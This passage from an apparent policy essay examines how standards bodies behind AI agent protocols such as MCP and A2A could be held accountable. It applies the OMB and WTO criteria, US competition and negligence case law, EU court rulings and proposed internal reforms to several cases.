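NIST has acted mainly as a participant. It brought hundreds of organisations into a discussion of delegation and approval and produced useful guidance on tokens, but the initiative has not visibly changed a rule in MCP or A2A. NIST's influence depends on people accepting its advice. The US government had more influence over TCP/IP because it funded the work and was an early user. The nearest equivalent today would be a government purchasing rule for agents.

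Criticizing the protocol took the NSA less effort and produced something more specific. Anyone who manages MCP servers can use its list, and the maintainers can't easily dismiss it as marketing, as they might a security company's report. A critic can also publish without anyone's agreement. But the maintainers don't have to answer the NSA, and most of its complaints about the protocol still applied after the July release.

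Of the efforts described here, only the EU's law can oblige a company to let a person stop an agent, whatever the protocol permits. It has achieved the least in practice so far, because its high-risk duties haven't started and cover few of the agents people use. The EU also depends on the same kind of expert committee that it is supposed to hold to a public purpose.

Critics of public standard-setting say it is too slow for this technology, and the dates support them. Between the Commission's request in 2023 and the end of 2026, Anthropic released MCP, its maintainers adopted a registration method, judged it inadequate and deprecated it, and tens of thousands of servers went online. Delay also hurts people who want strict rules, because the late standards helped to justify postponing duties under EU law. An open process outside government is not much faster, since Web Bot Auth took ten months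 to adopt a first draft.

But the objection applies mainly to technical detail. If a government had written Dynamic Client Registration into law in spring 2025, when MCP recommended it, companies might now be legally required to use a method that lets attackers impersonate applications. By contrast, lawmakers finished Article 14 before MCP existed, yet its requirement that a person be able to stop the system applies as well to an agent with a hundred tools as it did to the software they knew. Governments can take their time if they legislate for results of this kind and leave the message formats to engineers. They then need a quicker way to check whether products deliver those results, and a contract clause or a published test would take far less time than a harmonised standard.

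## Ways to hold a standards body accountable, tested on the cases

Governments were judging private standards bodies by published criteria long before agent protocols existed. Anyone can use those criteria to criticise the organisation behind a protocol, but to force a change, people need a court, a reform inside the organisation or a large customer.

### Two published tests

In Circular A-119, the White House's budget office, OMB (2016), tells federal agencies to use "voluntary consensus standards" instead of writing their own, unless that would be unlawful or impractical. The process behind such a standard needs five attributes:

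- openness: interested parties get meaningful opportunities to take part, without discrimination
- balance: a broad range of parties takes part, and no single interest dominates
- due process: procedures are public, and participants get adequate notice, time to review drafts, access to one another's objections and an impartial way to resolve conflicts
- appeal: somebody impartial hears complaints about procedure
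- consensus: participants reach general agreement, though not necessarily unanimity, after a fair hearing of objections.

These words have no generally accepted definition, and organisations apply them differently (Contreras, 2019, *Understanding “Balance” Requirements for Standards-Development Organizations*). The most concrete version of balance comes from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which accredits US standards developers. Under the historical criteria that ANSI (2021) describes, no interest category may fill more than a third of a group that writes safety-related standards, or a majority of any other group.

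In 2000, the World Trade Organization's committee on technical barriers to trade agreed on six principles: transparency, openness, impartiality and consensus, effectiveness and relevance, coherence, and attention to the constraints on developing countries (reprinted in WTO, *TBT Committee Decisions and Recommendations since 1 January 1995*, 2017). The principles have legal consequences because WTO members must base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless those would be ineffective or inappropriate. According to the Trade Compliance Center's *What are International Standards?*, a US Commerce Department page, the US and its recent trade partners use the principles to decide whether an international standard exists. Weiss (2016) argues that a body's process matters, not its name. The article was published by ASTM, a private US standards body that benefits from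 this reading.

MCP does well on transparency, since anyone can read its drafts and comment on them. It does worse on impartiality. The process should not favour particular suppliers, but employees of a few suppliers make all the decisions. The WTO also wants standards bodies to find "tangible ways" of helping developing countries take part. Participation in MCP is free, which helps, but its governance rules don't mention developing countries.

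### Three organisations against A-119

The table applies OMB's five attributes. Some of the evidence on the Agentic AI Foundation comes from *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (Nalley, 2026), written by the chair of the foundation's board, who works for Amazon.

| | Agentic AI Foundation | MCP's maintainers | IETF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | Partly. Anyone can watch the Technical Committee and all members can join working groups, but the top tier is full | Partly. Anyone can comment and attend meetings, but the leads appoint or approve the people who decide | Yes. Anyone can join a working group and object |
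| Balance | No. Platinum companies are entitled to eight of nine board seats | No. All eight decision-makers work for platinum companies | Partly. The nominating committee limits each employer's share, but companies pay for much of the work |
| Due process | Partly. The charter is public, but Bucknall and colleagues found no conflict-of-interest policy | Partly. Sponsors record feedback on proposals, but either lead can veto the result | Yes. Chairs must deal with each objection |
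| Appeal | Apparently not. Nalley describes none | Partly. Authors can appeal to the core maintainers if a group's lead closes their proposal, but nobody hears appeals against the lead maintainers | Yes. Complaints can go as far as the Internet Architecture Board |
| Consensus | No. Platinum members vote, and three of them have a veto | Partly. Working groups need consensus, but the core maintainers then vote | Yes. Chairs look for rough consensus |

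The foundation's result is a little harsh, because OMB was thinking mainly of groups that write standards, and the foundation hosts projects without writing their specifications. The IETF's result may be generous, because it is based on the IETF's rules, and few consumer groups can spare someone to use them.

Balance is the clearest failure. Most platinum companies sell AI or cloud services, so MCP's maintainers would almost certainly break even ANSI's looser rule, which bars any one interest group from holding a majority. The foundation's board is slightly more varied because Bloomberg has a seat and a Shopify employee represents the gold members. Even if both count as users, sellers are entitled to seven of the nine seats. The foundation's seven working groups, on subjects such as security and agentic commerce, can only make proposals to the board and the Technical Committee. The Linux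 Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members* (2026), published in May, lists government agencies and national laboratories among the new members, but as associates they have no vote.

A federal agency can still use MCP despite a low score. If no suitable consensus standard exists, OMB tells agencies to consider other standards that meet their needs and are widely used in the market. But officials should also weigh whether fees keep out small companies, public interest groups and the general public, so they have reason to question the platinum tier, which the Agentic AI Foundation's *Members* page marks "Not Available".

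### Competition law

*Balance Requirements for Standards Development Organizations* (Baron, Contreras and Larouche, 2021) traces these criteria partly to competition law, under which standards bodies have lost some expensive cases.

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a boiler code that most US states had written into law. Hydrolevel made a device that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low. An executive of the dominant rival, McDonnell & Miller, was vice-chairman of the subcommittee that interpreted the relevant part of the code. He and his colleagues had the company send the society a question about such devices. The subcommittee's chairman helped draft the question and wrote the answer, which implied that Hydrolevel's product was unsafe. McDonnell & Miller's salespeople then showed the answer to customers. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel*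 (1982), the Supreme Court held the society liable because the men had acted with its apparent authority, even though it had neither approved the scheme nor gained from it.

*Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned the participants in a standards body. Indian Head made plastic tubing for electrical wires and wanted the National Fire Protection Association's electrical code to allow it. An expert panel agreed, but the association's members had to approve the change at their annual meeting. Allied Tube, the largest US maker of steel tubing, and its allies paid for 230 people to join, attend and vote no. The proposal lost by 394 to 390. Allied Tube had broken none of the association's rules, and it argued that it was only lobbying, since many governments routinely adopted the code. The Supreme Court held that the legal protection for lobbying a legislature did not cover this campaign inside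 a private association.

A similar claim over the Model Context Protocol (MCP) would at least have a defendant, because the project belongs to a legal entity, LF Projects. The claimant would have to show an agreement between separate companies, harm to competition in a market, and a loss caused by that harm. A core maintainer who used an official interpretation of MCP to make a competitor's server look unsafe would come close to the facts of *Hydrolevel*. *Allied Tube* fits less well because it involved packing a meeting to win a vote, which would be unnecessary at MCP, where all eight voters already work for the leading companies.

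OX Security's complaint wouldn't qualify either. Anthropic's decision on launch commands may have left products insecure, but it didn't exclude a competitor. A complaint from a user whose agent deletes a folder would fail for the same reason.

The procedures in the table could still affect how severe a competition case is. US courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as illegal "per se", without examining their effects. A 2004 law exempts standards bodies from this treatment for their standards work, but it defines them by the same five attributes. Contreras (2019) describes how a company called NSS sued AMTSO, a group that sets standards for testing anti-malware products. AMTSO claimed the exemption, and the Justice Department intervened to argue that whether AMTSO qualified was a question of fact. An organisation that scores badly on balance and appeals therefore risks not qualifying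 for the exemption. Even if it qualifies, the law doesn't protect its member companies.

### Negligence

People harmed by a bad standard would more naturally sue for negligence, but they would first have to show that its authors owed them a duty of care.

The best precedent for holding a standards body liable is *Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks*, which New Jersey's Supreme Court decided in 1996. A patient caught HIV from a transfusion during heart surgery in 1984. There was no test for the virus then, but blood banks could have screened donors for signs of hepatitis B, which many donors with HIV also had. The association had not recommended this. A jury assigned it 30% of the fault, and the court upheld the verdict. The judges emphasised that the association inspected and accredited blood banks, that the banks followed its standards, and that it had invited the public to rely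 on those standards.

An Illinois appeals court reached the opposite result in *Bailey v. Edward Hines Lumber* (1999). Carpenters were hurt when roof trusses collapsed during construction, and they sued the Truss Plate Institute, a trade association that published advice on bracing trusses. The court found that the institute owed them no duty because it couldn't make anyone follow its advice. The two decisions suggest that an organisation's control over the people who use its standard matters more than the standard's quality.

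MCP's maintainers look more like the Truss Plate Institute. They don't inspect or accredit hosts, and a company can ignore every SHOULD. Their position is weakest on the launch-command problem, because they also publish the official kits, which run inside other companies' products. Since OX's report, they can't say they were unaware of the danger.

A claimant would still face two obstacles. The open-source licence disclaims liability, which matters for companies that accepted it, but probably not for their customers whose computers an attacker took over. US courts also rarely allow negligence claims for purely financial losses. The patient in *Snyder* had HIV, whereas most victims of an insecure agent will have lost money or data.

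Claimants are more likely to sue the company that built or deployed the agent than the standards body. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) reports that California sued the OpenAI Foundation on 16 November 2026, alleging that OpenAI endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards. Such a case could influence protocols indirectly, since a company that may have to pay for its agents' actions has reason to want better records of who approved those actions.

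### European courts

In *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (2016), a builder sued its supplier after floors and ceilings cracked in a youth centre in Dublin. The crushed rock under the building contained pyrite, and the dispute depended partly on a harmonised standard for such material. The EU's Court of Justice held that it could interpret the standard, since a private body had written it at the European Commission's request and the *Official Journal* had published its reference. But the Court left the Irish courts free to decide the contract claim under Irish law.

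In *Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know v Commission* (2024), two non-profits asked for free access to four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused because the standards were copyrighted. The Court of Justice overruled it, finding an overriding public interest in letting people read texts that are part of EU law.

Neither decision covers MCP or A2A, because the Commission didn't request them and the *Official Journal* doesn't list them. Judges could become involved if a European committee built part of MCP into a harmonised standard, such as one on human oversight. The right to read the text would add little, since anyone can already download both specifications. That right will be more useful to developers who must follow Europe's coming AI standards, which national standards bodies normally sell.

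### Reforms inside the organisations

Courts act after the damage is done, and only for people with the right kind of claim. The table lists changes that the organisations could make themselves or a customer could demand.

| Reform | Who proposes or already uses it | What MCP has now |
|---|---|---|
| Elected or removable maintainers | Bucknall and colleagues point to Kubernetes, PyTorch and the IETF | The leads appoint and remove core maintainers |
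| Seats for users and affected groups | The Cloud Native Computing Foundation has a body for users | None |
| Conflict-of-interest rules | Bucknall and colleagues criticise their absence at the foundation | An expectation that maintainers put the project first |
| Published reasons for rejecting safety proposals | OMB requires access to objections, and MCP records feedback on formal proposals | No equivalent for vulnerability reports |
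| Independent security review before release | The IETF's Security Directorate reviews drafts | Authors assess the security of their own proposals |
| Conformance tests | MCP's maintainers require them for many new rules | No test for rules without observable behaviour |
| Conditions in public contracts | Bucknall and colleagues suggest that agencies require certified servers | Left to each buyer |

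Bucknall and colleagues present the IETF as an inspiration rather than a model to copy exactly. They also leave open how an organisation could be both quick and representative.

Elections would be the biggest change for MCP. Under Model Context Protocol's *Contributor Ladder*, a majority of the core maintainers can nominate a new core maintainer for the leads to approve, or the leads can appoint one directly. Model Context Protocol's *Maintainer Update* (2026) announced Den Delimarsky's promotion to lead in April 2026, and nobody outside the leadership had a vote on it.

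A conflict-of-interest rule could require maintainers to declare their employer's stake in a proposal and, in serious cases, to abstain from voting on it. *Hydrolevel* shows why standards bodies adopt such rules. Abstention works when one company has an unusual interest, as Anthropic did when OX criticised a design Anthropic had written, but it works badly when every voter has the same interest. Most of the maintainers' employers sell AI applications, so a strict rule could leave hardly anyone to vote on user consent.

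The maintainers already publish more reasons than many companies do. Model Context Protocol's *Working Group Charter Template* requires a group lead who closes a proposal to document why. But rejections were hard to find in the protocol's official index, *Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs)*. In May 2026 its summary listed 32 final proposals and 4 accepted ones, with no figure for rejections. Perhaps the maintainers formally reject very few, because an unpopular idea never finds a sponsor. An outsider who wants to know which safety ideas failed would then have to search old discussions.

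Conformance tests have a gap that affects the consent rule. The Model Context Protocol guidelines require tests only for capitalised key words. The opening page's "must" on consent is in lower case, so it wouldn't require a test even if somebody proposed it again today. The guidelines also exempt proposals with no observable effect on the protocol, including recommendations for "implementation-hardening", which probably covers a safer way to start local servers.

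Public procurement has become a weaker tool in the US. On 23 January 2026, OMB withdrew common requirements for secure software development by federal contractors (Brown, 2026, *OMB Rescinds Secure Software Development Mandate in Favor of a Risk-Based Approach*). Agency heads remain responsible for their own networks and can still use the earlier material (Mondaq, *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda*). So one department could require its AI suppliers to record every approval while another requires nothing. A supplier is less likely to redesign a product for one department than for the whole government.

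### Would they have changed the outcome?

The table gives a judgment on each remedy in five of the earlier cases, assuming that it had been in place at the time.

| Remedy | Consent wording in MCP | Launch commands | Approvals in A2A | Ticket for the wrong day | Removal from a registry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition law | No | No | No | No | Only if competitors colluded |
| Negligence claims | Unlikely | Possible | Unlikely | Unlikely | No |
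| EU court rulings on standards | No | No | No | No | No |
| Elected or removable leaders | Unlikely | Possible | Unlikely | No | Unlikely |
| Seats for users | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Conflict-of-interest rules | Unlikely | Possible | Possible | Unlikely | Possible |
| Published reasons | Possible | Possible | Unlikely | Unlikely | Likely |
| Independent security review | Likely | Likely, if before the first release | Possible | Unlikely | No |
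| Conformance tests | Unlikely | No | Possible | No | No |
| Public contracts | Likely, for government suppliers | Possible | Possible | No | Unlikely |

**Consent.** An outside reviewer would very probably have asked whether the lower-case "must" was a requirement, and the maintainers would have had to decide. They might have chosen a clear SHOULD. A users' representative would have had more reason to argue that users MUST be able to refuse. Such a rule would suit both published tests, because OMB and the WTO favour standards that specify results over those that specify designs. Elections might not have helped, since the voters would be developers, and many developers of autonomous agents see confirmations as a hindrance.

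**Launch commands.** Timing matters most in this case. In autumn 2024, a reviewer could have asked what happens when a stranger writes the configuration, and a change then would have broken nobody's servers. But MCP was still one company's project, so no foundation could have imposed a review. By April 2026, the most useful remedy was a duty to answer each of OX's proposals separately and in public. Anthropic could have rejected manifest-only execution as too disruptive, but it would have needed another reason to refuse the declared "dangerous mode".

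**Approvals.** It is hard to write a test for an approval without deciding what it covers. If A2A's committee had required a conformance test for the "auth-required" state, the test's author would soon have had to ask whether the 14:22 approval was still valid at 14:40. The committee could then have answered or recorded that it had no answer. A conflict-of-interest rule would have made Microsoft and Cisco declare that they sell identity systems, but their declarations would not have produced a common format.

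Blycha and colleagues, whose proposal is much more ambitious, argue that current protocols can show that an agent had technical permission, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly granted the authority. They would have an independent registry link every agent to an identified person or organisation, and software check a machine-readable legal document before each act. For the restart of `payments-api`, that document could state who may approve it and for how long. This would fill the gap in A2A, but only between organisations that join the system. Somebody would also have to run the registry, and they list its governance among their open questions.

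**The ticket.** No reform of a standards body would directly make anyone other than the buyer pay the 390 euros. A consumer representative in the FIDO group that is developing AP2 could press for a standard travel-date field, which would have let the airline's software refuse the order. Conformance tests would have helped more with a different AP2 error, the confusion between euros and cents in its spending limits. Blycha and colleagues' registry would make the agent's provider easier to identify, but the buyer already knows who the provider is and lacks a rule that makes the provider pay.

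**Registry removals** are the easiest case to fix. If a registry had to send each publisher the reason for a removal and let someone uninvolved hear the appeal, an honest developer could correct a mistake within days. The operator could still take malware down first and explain afterwards. Competition law might help a developer whose competitors had agreed to keep them out, but in the US a single company can usually refuse to list a competitor's app.

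### What the remedies cost

The most obvious drawback is delay, which varies a lot between remedies. Publishing a reason takes an afternoon, while a full IETF-style process can take years. An independent security review falls in between, and MCP's new calendar leaves about ten weeks for one between the proposal deadline and the release. The index held only 36 final and accepted proposals by May 2026, so the number of documents isn't overwhelming. Somebody would have to pay qualified reviewers, though, and urgent security fixes would need an exception.

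Well-funded groups can capture almost any open process. If MCP's active contributors elected the core maintainers, a large company could assign fifty engineers to contribute for a few months and then vote. *Allied Tube* involved much the same tactic. The IETF's cap on members from one employer is a good defence, and a foundation could easily copy it. Seats for users can be captured in another way, because they may go to banks and retailers that deploy agents, whose interests differ from those of a customer who disputes a charge. A consumer organisation would represent that customer better, but it would probably need money for a technical expert, most obviously from the companies it is supposed to check.

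Lawsuits could discourage people from taking part. Justice Byron White, dissenting in *Allied Tube*, feared that the threat of liability would inhibit frank discussion in standards bodies. The concern is smaller for MCP's leaders, whose employers can afford lawyers, than for someone who maintains a free server at weekends. A 1997 federal law protects unpaid volunteers at non-profit organisations from most negligence claims, but it is less clear whether it covers engineers who do the work as part of their jobs. Claims against the foundation or its large members would deter fewer volunteers than claims against individuals.

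Negligence law could also make the specifications worse. If a duty of care depends on control and reliance, as *Snyder* and *Bailey* suggest, a cautious lawyer would advise the maintainers to write fewer safety rules, prefer SHOULD to MUST, and tell users not to rely on them. The official MCP Registry already warns users to expect little or no moderation. Contract conditions don't have this side effect, because the supplier who signs the contract is responsible for the product whatever the specification requires.
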